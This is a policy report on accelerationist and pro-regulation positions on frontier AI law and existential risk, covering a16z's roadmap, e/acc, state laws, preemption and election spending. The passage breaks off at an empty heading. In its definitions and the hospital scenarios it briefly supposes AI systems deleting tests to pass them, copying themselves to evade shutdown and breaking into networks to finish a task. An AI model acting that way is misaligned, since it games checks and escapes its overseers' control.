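# Accelerationist proposals on AI regulation and the existential risk of unregulated AI development

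## The dispute and its terms

Accelerationists want artificial intelligence (AI) to advance faster and oppose legal limits on how companies build AI models. Their opponents want such limits because they fear that companies racing to build more capable systems, with no duty to check them first, could cause human extinction or leave people permanently unable to control them. Much of the dispute is about US law. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law at the start of December 2026, as Keith reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

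State legislatures have been busier. In *Mapping AI Policy*, the legal scholars Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) count more than 1,200 AI bills in the states in 2025, almost 150 of which became law. But the total is a poor guide to this dispute, because the press uses "AI legislation" for everything from rules on deepfakes (fabricated images or recordings of real people) to rules on biased hiring software. Of the six kinds of harm Curl and Rozenshtein distinguish, security threats are closest to what accelerationists and their opponents are arguing about.

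### The risks at issue

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as Anthropic's Mythos 5 in mid-2026. Because the frontier moves, lawmakers need a measurable definition, and they often use the amount of computation that went into training a model. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the House of Representatives, covers only developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Such a threshold is only a rough guide to danger, because a smaller model trained more cleverly can fall below it and still be dangerous.

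Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of an equally permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed everyone would be a clear example, but a disaster that killed a million people would not count if the survivors could rebuild.

Three further terms describe how AI might lead to existential catastrophe. Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. A harmless example is a programming assistant that is told to make software pass its tests and deletes the tests instead. Loss of control occurs when people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. For example, a system might copy itself onto computers its developer cannot find and keep working after the developer switches off the original. Misuse occurs when people deliberately use AI to cause harm, as when someone with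 no training in biology gets a model to guide them through making a pathogen.

AI can cause harm through misuse, when a model does what a harmful user wants, or through misalignment, when it produces a result that nobody wanted. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-established organisation devoted to existential risk from AI, bases its case on misalignment. In *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), Oldenburg and Papyshev quote MIRI's prediction that a misaligned superintelligence, an AI that surpasses human intelligence, "will be motivated to take actions that disempower and wipe out humanity".

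### An attack on a hospital

Suppose a criminal gang rents access to a frontier model, uses it to find a flaw in a hospital's computer network, and locks the patient records until the hospital pays. Who is liable, and when does the law apply?

Use-based regulation punishes harmful uses of AI but does not restrict how developers build models. If a gang uses AI to find a software flaw and extort victims, it is liable under the same computer intrusion and extortion laws that would apply if it had found the flaw by hand, and prosecutors step in once a crime has been committed. Matt Perault of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) defends this approach in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025) by comparing AI to a hammer. If someone hurts another person with a hammer, he writes, the law holds the attacker to account, and lawmakers do not set up a separate regime for how manufacturers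 make hammers.

The hospital might also sue the company that built the model. The outcome would then depend on ordinary liability law. In a negligence case, the court would consider questions such as whether the company could have foreseen this misuse and whether it took reasonable care. Accelerationists generally prefer to rely on this existing law. *A guide to crafting a liability regime*, from the firm a16z, argues that existing liability law is flexible enough to adapt to AI, while compulsory audits and disclosures would take money and time that start-ups do not have.

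Development regulation gives those who build models duties that apply before any harm occurs. A developer might have to test whether its model can break into networks, publish the results, let an outside auditor check them, or obtain a licence before release. A developer that skipped a required test would be breaking the law even if no gang ever used the model. The appeal of such rules is that they could prevent the attack on the hospital, which is especially important if the gang is in a country that will not extradite it. But the hospital's own technicians also need to be able to find flaws in order to repair them. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that a rule restricting offensive capabilities may degrade beneficial ones too, and that interventions become less precise the further they are from the eventual harm.

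Suppose instead that there is no gang, and an AI system working on an unrelated task breaks into the hospital's network because the files there would help it finish. The hammer comparison fits this case badly because there is no human attacker. Courts could still hold the developer or the company running the system liable, and the hospital could recover. If the harm were extinction, no court would be left to hear the case, and the threat of damages deters a company only to the extent that it believes the harm could happen. The choice between the two kinds of regulation therefore depends heavily on which risks one takes seriously. The use-based approach has much to recommend it for fraud or ransomware, but it has a major gap in dealing with loss of control.

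### What "unregulated" means

Almost nobody proposes that AI should have no law at all. In an interview in Marketplace's *The case for a comprehensive federal law to oversee AI* (2025), Perault raised the question of whether his side was arguing for no action, and answered that "that's not the position that our firm takes". In *How should AI be regulated*, his firm, a16z, says it wants the government to enforce criminal, civil rights, consumer protection and antitrust law against people who break it with AI. The firm goes a little further in *A roadmap for federal AI legislation*, which includes a national standard for the transparency of AI models among its nine proposals. If binding, such a standard would be a light form of development regulation.

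In this report, "unregulated" AI development means that ordinary criminal and liability law applies, but companies have no binding duties specific to building frontier models. They may still test their models and publish the results, but they are free to stop.

Even without a statute, the government can restrict AI companies, and a company then has no written rules to cite when an official orders it to stop. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department issued a national-security directive that cut off foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Freedom Bunker, a partisan outlet, reports in *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) that Anthropic could not check its users' citizenship and blocked everyone, after what the company described as about 90 minutes' warning. Two weeks later, Constantin (2026), in *Silicon Valley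 paid to kill AI regulation, now it wants the rules*, relayed a Politico report that AI executives who had backed President Trump's deregulation were calling his ad hoc crackdown worse than anything President Biden had proposed.

In the United States, federal law can override state law, which is called preemption. If Congress overrode the states' rules for developers without imposing duties of its own, frontier development would be unregulated in the sense just given. Under floor preemption, stricter state laws survive, and Broadband Breakfast reports that one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors proposed in November 2026 to rewrite the bill to allow this. A state-law moratorium is a cruder measure that bars states from making or enforcing AI laws for a period. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to strike a ten-year moratorium from a budget bill. A moratorium is easily confused with a pause,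 which is close to its opposite because it restricts developers rather than legislators.

### The range of positions

The most permissive position is effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that began in 2022. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who helped found it under the pseudonym Beff Jezos, embraces the label. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) object to top-down control of technology in general, arguing that over-regulation suppresses the variety that produces progress. The next most permissive position is use-based regulation, which Perault holds. He argues for it on grounds of consumer protection and competition, without calling himself an accelerationist.

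Transparency duties are the first step in regulating development. The developer still decides what is safe enough, but must disclose how it decides and what has gone wrong. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, wrote a bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It died after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Keith reports that Fiefia will bring it back. Audits add an outsider who checks the developer's account. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, sponsors the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits of the largest developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

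Under licensing, an outside body can refuse to let a developer release a model. *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (2026) reports that Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, has called for a federal agency like those for nuclear power and aviation, and for criminal penalties for releasing a model without certification. The position of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is close to this one but does not fit it neatly, because he wants to slow frontier AI development without stopping it. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes his plan as a mixture of export controls on chips and an agreement with China that would ban some dangerous uses of AI and require testing.

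A pause temporarily halts the training or release of more capable models by all developers. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan in November 2026, asked for "a pause in AI frontier development" as his "absolute minimum", according to Freedom Bunker. A ban is a halt with no end date. MIRI comes closest to proposing one, calling for an international response that would either halt AI development or strictly regulate it before it becomes unmanageable.

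Not everyone fits on this line. Oldenburg and Papyshev describe critical AI scholars who favour regulation but regard talk of extinction as a distraction from surveillance, labour exploitation and racial bias. Accelerationists also differ among themselves. The investor Songyee Yoon said in Marketplace's *For some “AI accelerationists,” the goal is superhuman intelligence ASAP* (2025) that there are degrees of accelerationism, and that most people in the technology business want AI to improve in one way or another.

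### From philosophy to policy

The theorist Benjamin Noys coined "accelerationism", as e-flux recounts, as a critical term for French thinkers of the 1970s who hoped to break through the limits of capitalism by turning its own forces against it. Nick Land, a British philosopher who developed their ideas at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, still favoured acceleration but gave up on escaping capitalism. In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017), Land describes capitalism as a runaway process that grows in order to grow, with mankind as "its temporary host, not its master". In May 2022 Verdon announced "effective accelerationism" on Twitter, which The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* treats as the movement's debut. A footnote in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* credits Land with the view of capitalism as a form of intelligence. By March 2023 the founders were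 explaining their ideas to Marc Andreessen, the co-founder of a16z, in a live conversation preserved as diyhpl.us' *Twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023); Verdon recalled that they had bonded over mocking effective altruists and AI safety advocates. That October Andreessen (2023) wrote "We believe in accelerationism" in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* and borrowed Land's phrase "techno-capital machine", but reversed its meaning by describing a machine that serves people. Andreessen became a major donor to President Trump, whose executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes. He and his partner Ben Horowitz then gave $25 million each to a campaign network that wants one federal law to override the states; Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*,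 reports that the network lost all three competitive general-election races it picked in November 2026. These personal and financial links between Land and Washington do not show that his philosophy decided any policy, and the usual arguments in Congress, about China and start-ups, do not depend on it.

(Far-right extremists who hope to hasten society's collapse through violence also use the word. They have no part in this dispute.)

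### Three questions

Most arguments between the two sides mix up three questions: how large the risk is, whether regulation would reduce it, and what drawbacks regulation would have. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser until March 2026, has answered each in remarks collected in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). He grants that an AI beyond human control is a legitimate worry but thinks companies have "hyped up" the danger beyond any evidence. He predicts that China would win if American models had to wait for government approval. He also expects approval to bring long delays and regulatory capture, in which established firms shape the rules to shut out competitors.

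Accepting one of these answers does not require accepting the others. Someone who thinks extinction quite likely could still oppose an American licensing law because it would give the lead to less careful developers abroad, while someone who thinks the risk tiny could support transparency duties because they cost little.

Theoretical arguments about the size of the risk can show whether a catastrophe scenario is coherent and what would have to be true for it to happen, but they cannot supply a probability on their own. Experiments test whether current AI models already do some of what the theory predicts, usually in situations that researchers have set up. Real-world incidents show what models do outside experiments, though on a scale far below extinction. Surveys collect the judgement of people who have thought about the risk, but these people have no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate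 a rate.

Whether regulation would reduce the risk depends mostly on how companies and governments behave. Useful evidence includes models of competition, developers' record of regulating themselves, and experience with earlier rules for dangerous products. As LawAI describes the difficulty, if only American companies slow down, the risk would come from Chinese models instead. An experiment showing that a model deceives its testers does not help determine whether this would happen.

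The cost of AI regulation includes the effects of compliance on companies, which economists have long studied, and benefits that are delayed or lost. Andreessen has these benefits in mind when he writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions, as Broadband Breakfast points out. Because the estimate concerns state AI laws in general, it is of little use to a legislator who wants to know the cost of testing a handful of frontier models.

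## What accelerationists propose

Most accelerationist policy papers deal with start-ups, liability and the powers of the states. Effective accelerationism, however, began with a theory about thermodynamics. Verdon and his co-author bayeslord set it out in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of short points ranging from the origin of life to the spread of intelligence beyond the solar system.

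### The argument from physics

The list starts with dissipative adaptation, an idea of the physicist Jeremy England. When energy flows through matter, as sunlight does through a pond, the matter can settle into arrangements that absorb more of the energy and release it as heat. The idea builds on the Crooks fluctuation theorem, which relates the probability of a process to the probability of the same process running backwards:

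P(forward) / P(backward) = e^(σ/k)

Here σ is the entropy that the process produces (roughly, how far energy has spread out into a form that can do no work), and k is a constant of nature. Verdon and bayeslord conclude that futures in which matter captures more usable energy and turns it into entropy are exponentially more likely. They treat evolution as a special case of this tendency, because living things do this well by copying themselves.

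The theorem does not support a claim that strong, because it compares a process with its own reversal and does not rank different futures by the energy they consume. For example, a burnt forest will almost certainly never unburn itself, but that does not mean it was likely to catch fire.

Some accelerationists extend their argument about cells to economies. They say intelligence lets an organism adapt within its own lifetime by spotting patterns that lead to resources. They describe companies and states as "meta-organisms" made of many people, which also compete for resources. They call capitalism a form of intelligence because it directs those resources towards the companies that are useful to civilisation as a whole. The metaphor is reasonable, since prices collect information that no single person has. But a market responds only to what somebody pays for, so if a company's product puts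 strangers at risk and the company never has to compensate them, the price doesn't reflect that risk.

The argument against regulation comes from Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, according to which the average fitness of a population rises in proportion to its variance in fitness. Suppose half the bacteria in a dish leave one descendant each and the other half leave three, for an average of two. In the next generation, three-quarters of the bacteria belong to the faster kind, and the average rises to 2.5. If every bacterium had left two descendants, there would have been no variance, and the average would have stayed at two. Verdon and bayeslord apply this to technology. They argue that a market full of different experiments finds the good ones sooner, and that a regulator who makes every company work in the same way removes the variation that progress depends on.

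However, selection improves the average by eliminating failures, which works only if the failures are survivable. A bad search engine loses its users without doing much harm. If an AI system killed everyone, nothing would be left for selection to improve.

Verdon and bayeslord's case against central control is the best part of their notes, and it owes little to physics. They argue that regulators use simple models of a chaotic system and see only part of it, that information decays as it travels up a hierarchy, and that a corrupt official at the top damages everything below. They think even total surveillance would not help, because officials can act only on models that humans can understand. Friedrich Hayek made a similar argument against economic planning in the 1940s, and it is a good reason not to let a ministry decide which AI products a country needs. It is a weaker reason to oppose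 a rule that developers must test whether their models help people make pathogens, because an inspector can check the test without a theory of the whole economy. The argument also counts against their own optimism, because if nobody can predict how a complex system will respond to interference, nobody can be sure that it will turn out well when left alone. On this point, they rely on what they call "faith" in the process of adaptation.

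Even if the universe favoured growth, it would not follow that people ought to help. The notes describe e/acc as following the "will of the universe", and a reader's comment below them imagines a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because it is the will of the universe that the nutrients in her body return to the ecosystem. The comment is unkind but fair, because disease and decay are also physical tendencies, and medicine consists of resisting them. Verdon could better defend his position by arguing that growth has given people longer and richer lives and that they should want more of it. But that argument rests on history and human welfare, and it would no longer hold if growth began to harm people.

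Selection for growth protects whatever contributes to growth, which need not include humans. Human labour has been indispensable so far, so societies that kept their people alive and educated have done well. Horses were indispensable on American farms until tractors did the work more cheaply, and then their numbers collapsed. The founders of e/acc profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence, and Verdon counts himself among the post-humanists, who expect intelligence to move into non-biological forms. The founders dismiss the worry that unconscious machines might replace conscious beings, because they expect conscious minds to outcompete "zombie" ones. They give no evidence for this, and if it were true it would preserve consciousness without necessarily preserving people. Someone who values successor minds as highly as human ones could accept that outcome,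 but most people would consider it extinction. The founders and their opponents therefore disagree less about what might happen than about whether it would be a loss.

### Andreessen's plan

Andreessen named Beff Jezos a "patron saint" of techno-optimism, according to 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*. Andreessen's own programme does not rely on Jezos's arguments from physics. He set it out in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay for a16z that Fortune (2023) covered that June.

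Wladawsky-Berger (2023) summarises the five recommendations at the end of the essay. Big AI companies should build as fast as they can, but should not be able to use claims about risk to win a government-protected cartel. Start-ups should have the same freedom and no government assistance. Open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify, should face no regulatory barriers. Society should use AI to defend itself against people who misuse it and to work on problems such as disease and climate change. Western companies, scientists and governments should use their full power to stop China's authoritarian vision of AI from prevailing. The last two recommendations would give the state a substantial role, so the plan is less libertarian than its reputation suggests.

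Andreessen discusses five supposed dangers of AI and accepts only one, that it will make it easier for bad people to do bad things. He answers that hacking the Pentagon and making a bioweapon are already crimes, and that he knows of no proposed misuse that is legal. He is probably right, but criminal law does little to deter a terrorist who expects to die. He also argues that a ban on AI would require a totalitarian world government, because AI is only "math and code" and will be everywhere, like air. This argument is strong for models people have already downloaded, but much weaker for frontier training, which takes large data centres of specialised chips that a government can find and count.

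Five supporting arguments recur in accelerationist writing:

- AI is a program rather than a living thing, so it has no wants that could lead it to kill people.
- Delay costs lives, because people will die of diseases that faster AI would have helped to cure.
- China would win the race if American developers slowed down.
- Regulation serves incumbents, because large companies can afford to comply with complicated rules and to help write them.
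- Regulation stifles innovation and may prevent breakthroughs as important as electricity or vaccines, a comparison that Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) takes from his manifesto.

Only the first of these is a denial that AI might turn against people. Someone who rejects the first could still be an accelerationist because of the others.

### The a16z roadmap

In January 2025, Perault argued for use-based regulation, which gave the programme a legislative principle. Besides the comparison with hammers, he appeals to the history of the internet. Congress did not regulate the protocols that carry web pages and email, and the law dealt with the people who used them for crime. The example is selective, because manufacturers of aircraft and medicines must satisfy a regulator before they sell anything. His more practical point is that compliance rules for developers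 do not help prosecutors convict fraudsters. He would rather give prosecutors technical training and the resources to enforce existing laws.

a16z's later roadmap for federal legislation is more detailed, and it is less hostile to rules than Perault's slogan suggests. It has nine pillars.

| Pillar | What a16z asks for | New duties on companies |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Punish harmful uses | Enforce existing criminal, civil rights, consumer and antitrust law, and fill any gaps | None |
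| 2. Protect children | Parental consent for under-13s; parental controls and disclosures for older minors; protocols for users at risk of self-harm | Yes, on providers of AI services |
| 3. Protect against catastrophic cyber and national security risks | A federal office to test for dangerous capabilities; antitrust exceptions so that companies can share warnings; government purchases of defensive AI | None stated |
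| 4. Model transparency | Publication of basic facts about each base model | Yes, on developers, with less powerful models exempt |
| 5. Federal and state roles | Congress leads on model development; states police harmful use and hear injury claims | None, though Congress could add some |
| 6. Talent | Retraining, apprenticeships and AI lessons in schools | None |
| 7. Infrastructure | Shared computing power and data through a new national institute; more energy | None |
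| 8. Research | Public funding for foundational work | None |
| 9. Government services | Plans and pilot projects for using AI in federal agencies | None |

Two pillars therefore accept duties on companies, but only the fourth covers model development itself. It would require developers to disclose who built the model, when it was released, what period its training data covers, its intended uses, the inputs it takes, the languages it supports, and its terms of use. a16z compares this to a nutrition label. The label would not cover dangerous capabilities, safety tests or accidents, so a company could fill it in truthfully without having run a safety test.

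The third pillar, the most relevant to existential risk, proposes an office that would measure whether models can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks and whether they can evade human control. The second is a surprising proposal from an accelerationist firm. But the roadmap would not require developers to submit models for testing before release, and it sets no consequences for models that do badly, so the office might discover a danger and have no power to act on it.

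Under the same pillar, the firm claims that AI creates no new net risk in cybersecurity because it strengthens attackers and defenders alike. This does not follow, because even if both sides find software flaws ten times faster, an attacker can exploit a flaw the same day, while a hospital may take months to install the fix. The imbalance could be worse in biology, where one group can release a pathogen and everyone else then needs a vaccine.

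### Defensive acceleration and the right to compute

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed an alternative called "d/acc" in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). The d stands for defence, decentralisation, democracy and differential development. Some technologies make it easier to attack and others make it easier to protect, and Buterin wants society to deliberately speed up the protective ones. His examples include better ventilation against airborne disease, early detection of outbreaks, and software that can be mathematically proven secure. Like the e/acc movement, he dislikes concentrated power, but unlike the movement, he cares which technologies come first.

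Buterin, who accepts the accelerationist label in modified form, later proposed stricter limits on AI development than most accelerationists would accept. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he considered liability rules first. If those proved too weak, he favoured building controls into industrial AI hardware that could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment, which would be close to a pause.

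The most powerful AI models are general-purpose, which is a problem for d/acc. A model that helps design vaccines may also help design pathogens, and investors put far more money into making models generally capable than into ventilation. Under d/acc, defensive work should keep pace with frontier AI, but the approach doesn't specify how much frontier development would have to slow down if defensive work fell behind. A government on either side of the larger dispute could still follow much of Buterin's advice, because better defences against pandemics are useful either way.

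Right-to-compute laws limit the government's power to restrict computing. Montana passed the first in 2025. Its Right to Compute Act lets the state restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources only where this is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest in public health or safety. That is close to the test American courts apply to limits on fundamental rights, and a state licensing scheme for AI training would have trouble passing it. The act contains one precaution, a risk-management policy for critical infrastructure that AI controls. The act binds Montana's authorities but not Congress, and a later legislature could repeal it.

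### Attempts to override the states

In January 2025, President Trump revoked an order by President Biden that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety-test results to the government. This removed the main federal duty on frontier developers, and the administration then turned to the states.

The House of Representatives' version of the ten-year moratorium, passed in May 2025, would have blocked state laws regulating AI models and systems. States could still have applied general laws, such as those against fraud, and laws that made AI easier to deploy. Senators made the ban a condition for receiving federal broadband money, then voted to remove it on July 1. Congress had no frontier rules to replace the state laws, and Leicht's *Failing the Future*, a spring 2026 critique of accelerationist strategy, calls this "empty" preemption. A later attempt to limit state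 laws through the annual defence bill also failed, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House releases AI policy framework focused on state regulations, power generation* (2026).

The administration's AI Action Plan, a strategy document that prohibited nothing, followed three weeks after the Senate vote. It recommended that the federal government steer AI funding away from states with burdensome rules, evaluate frontier models for national-security risks, and support research on controlling AI systems.

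Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), went further. Besides creating the litigation task force, it required the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws within 90 days. States with laws on the list would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund, much as the senators had planned. The order also directed other agencies to consider making their grants conditional on a state's promise not to enforce such laws.

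The list had to cover at least two kinds of state law. The first makes models alter "truthful outputs", and the order's example is Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, meaning unfair treatment by automated decisions. The second makes developers disclose information in ways that might violate the Constitution. The second matters more for existential risk, because a state has to compel disclosure to learn what a frontier developer has found in its safety tests. The order also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. This was the only part of the order that might have led to a new federal duty on developers, but the commission's deadline did not start running until Commerce had published its list. Commerce missed its March 11 deadline and had published nothing by March 27, according to Crossan,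 Franco and Serafino (2026) in *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law. A state willing to go to court and lose some federal money could keep enforcing its rules on developers. But pressure can work without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its law in May 2026, while lawsuits from Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department were still pending. The Electronic Privacy Information Center said the replacement removed important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast. Colorado's legislators had already postponed the original law in 2025, so the lawsuits were not the only reason for the change.

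### The March 2026 framework

On March 20, 2026, the White House told Congress what it wanted a federal AI law to contain, in a four-page, nonbinding document. *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that earlier White House documents covered only strategy, whereas this one asked for legislation.

Under the framework, Congress would stop states from regulating how companies develop models, and would limit developers' liability for unlawful acts that others commit with their systems. Federal agencies could not pressure AI companies to suppress lawful content. States would keep their general police powers, their control over where data centres go, their child-protection laws and their rules for government use of AI. The framework recommends new safeguards for minors and a law against unauthorised AI copies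 of a person's voice or likeness. It leaves copyright disputes over training data to the courts.

The framework would create no new regulator for frontier AI. National security agencies would develop the expertise to understand frontier systems and, in consultation with developers, plan for dealing with the dangers. Crossan and colleagues describe the section on safety and national security as intentionally high-level. They contrast the framework with a more demanding 291-page draft by Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, which includes duties of care for developers and a formal programme for evaluating advanced AI.

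The limit on liability is hard to reconcile with the case for use-based regulation, which relies on the courts to deal with negligent companies. In the hospital attack, the framework would restrict the hospital's claim against a developer that had released its model carelessly, leaving it to seek compensation from a criminal it might never find. a16z's roadmap is more cautious, since states could still hear injury claims and judges could consider a company's safeguards. Congress could avoid the problem by protecting only developers who had taken reasonable care, but then it or the courts would have to define reasonable care for a frontier model.

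### The FTC's proposed statement

In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, published a proposed policy statement in response to the executive order. The FTC (2026) starts from the expectation that AI systems are objective and accurate, so it argues that a company that distorts its system's answers for undisclosed ideological reasons may be deceiving its customers. It adds that federal law overrides a state law such as Colorado's where the two conflict. According to the law firm Spencer Fane (2026), ordinary mistakes would not count as deception, and companies could still block illegal content and prevent cyberattacks.

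Lawyers on different sides of technology policy doubt that the FTC has this power. TechFreedom, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, objected in March that the text of the relevant section of the FTC Act does not override any state law (*Letter re Deceptive AI Policy Statement Public Comments*, 2026). Courts have long let state consumer law stand unless it actually conflicts with the federal act. The digital-rights group EFF (2026) also argues that the proposal would violate free speech by making the commission judge which AI outputs are accurate enough.

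That second objection should trouble accelerationists. Andreessen warns in his essay against letting "thought police" decide what AI may say, but a federal agency is proposing to examine why a developer trained its model to answer as it does. The statement would restrict one choice in development and leave the testing of dangerous capabilities unchanged. It was still a proposal at the end of November 2026.

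### Leading the Future

Investors also tried to influence elections. Andreessen and Horowitz support Leading the Future, a campaign network that began in August 2025. It is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates. It was modeled on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which had spent heavily against selected candidates so that others would fear the same treatment. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes a network with one affiliate for Democrats, another for Republicans, and a non-profit arm that can run advertisements without naming its donors. *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (Scripps News, 2026) puts the network's funding at $125 million and lists Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, among the other donors.

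Its first major target was Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law and was running for Congress in Manhattan. The network spent $8 million against him, and he lost the Democratic primary in June 2026. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First, a rival network that favours stricter regulation and gets much of its money from Anthropic, had spent $15 million supporting him. Because the accelerationists won despite being outspent, it is hard to say how much their money mattered. Leicht had pointed out before the vote that a result with several possible explanations would do little to frighten other politicians. After OpenAI's employees protested, Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million.

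In the general election, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates the network backed won, with two races still undecided when NDTV Profit reported the results, but most of the winners were in safe seats. The network's Republican arm spent more than $500,000 each on Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, who both lost competitive races. In South Carolina, it and a closely linked committee spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham, according to a TechCrunch count cited in UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Trump had carried the state by 18 points. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won, including Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who had written state AI laws in California and Colorado.

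These results are weak evidence of how voters view frontier AI. Democrats did well almost everywhere. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) write in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that anger at data centres played a large part in the campaign. That anger has little to do with extinction. In exit polls cited by Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their decision, but the question combined the two.

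The network also cannot count on everyone it helped. It spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, who then backed state AI regulations that the network's donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails".

### After the midterms

Democrats won the House in November 2026, before accelerationists had got a preemption law through Congress. Broadband Breakfast reports that the original FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding duties on developers for transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. Lori Trahan, the act's Democratic co-sponsor, now proposes floor preemption, under which Congress would impose national duties on frontier developers and states could add more. This is nearly the reverse of what the White House asked for in March.

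Accelerationists can still prevent such a law. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate and that the president could veto whatever passed. But a deadlock gives accelerationists only half of their programme, because it spares developers new federal duties while leaving states free to impose their own. Leicht thinks waiting would also hurt accelerationists in the long run, because a serious AI accident could lead Congress to act hastily on ideas that only their opponents had developed. He advises them to help pass a broader law after the midterms that includes support for workers and some outside oversight. Leading the Future has said it will keep spending in 2028.

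## What supporters of regulation propose

Supporters of regulation agree that a developer should not be the only judge of whether its models are safe, but they disagree about how much power anyone else should have. California lets a company release any model as long as it discloses how it handles the risks, while MIRI would ban training runs far smaller than the ones companies carry out today. Most proposals fall between these two.

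### Disclosure and incident reports

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025. His office called it the first frontier AI safety law in the nation, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). The law's main duties apply to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires these companies to publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they test for catastrophic risks and what they do about them. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Extinction would be far worse, but the law's list of causes includes several ways it might begin, such as help with biological weapons or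 a model that evades its developer's control.

The company must also publish a report by the time it releases a new frontier model. Some of the contents would fit on a16z's nutrition label, but Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that a large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the role outsiders played in them. The company has 15 days to report a serious safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if harm is imminent, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

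The law reduces existential risk only indirectly. A published framework lets outside researchers look for gaps, and a company that ignores its own framework can be fined. Incident reports might help officials spot a pattern of small failures before a large one. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the strategy as starting with transparency to build evidence for later rules. The immediate change is modest because state transparency laws mostly require documents that the companies were already publishing voluntarily, as the legal researchers Winter and Bullock point out in *Radical Optionality* (2026). Still, a company under competitive pressure can no longer quietly stop publishing them.

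SB 53 has two large gaps. Developers choose their own risk thresholds, so they can comply with a weak framework. And a loss of control counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Suppose an AI system breaks into a hospital's network on its own and copies itself elsewhere, but no patient is hurt. The developer might have to report this if the model had deceived it in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. Otherwise, the state might not hear about the kind of near miss it most needs to study.

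After amendments, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, closely resembles California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets up a state office to oversee them. Neither state can block a model's release on the grounds that the model is dangerous.

Accelerationists object even to these measures. The White House opposed Utah's transparency bill although, as Broadband Breakfast notes, it used the same computation threshold and reserved its heaviest duties for companies earning at least $500 million a year. The usual argument about start-ups is weak against a bill with those thresholds. The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is stronger. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told a panel in December that some states require websites to check ages while restricting the personal data they need to do so,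 as Keith reports. Companies cannot easily obey both rules. But a company can meet both California's 15-day deadline for incident reports and New York's three-day deadline by reporting within three days.

### Radical optionality

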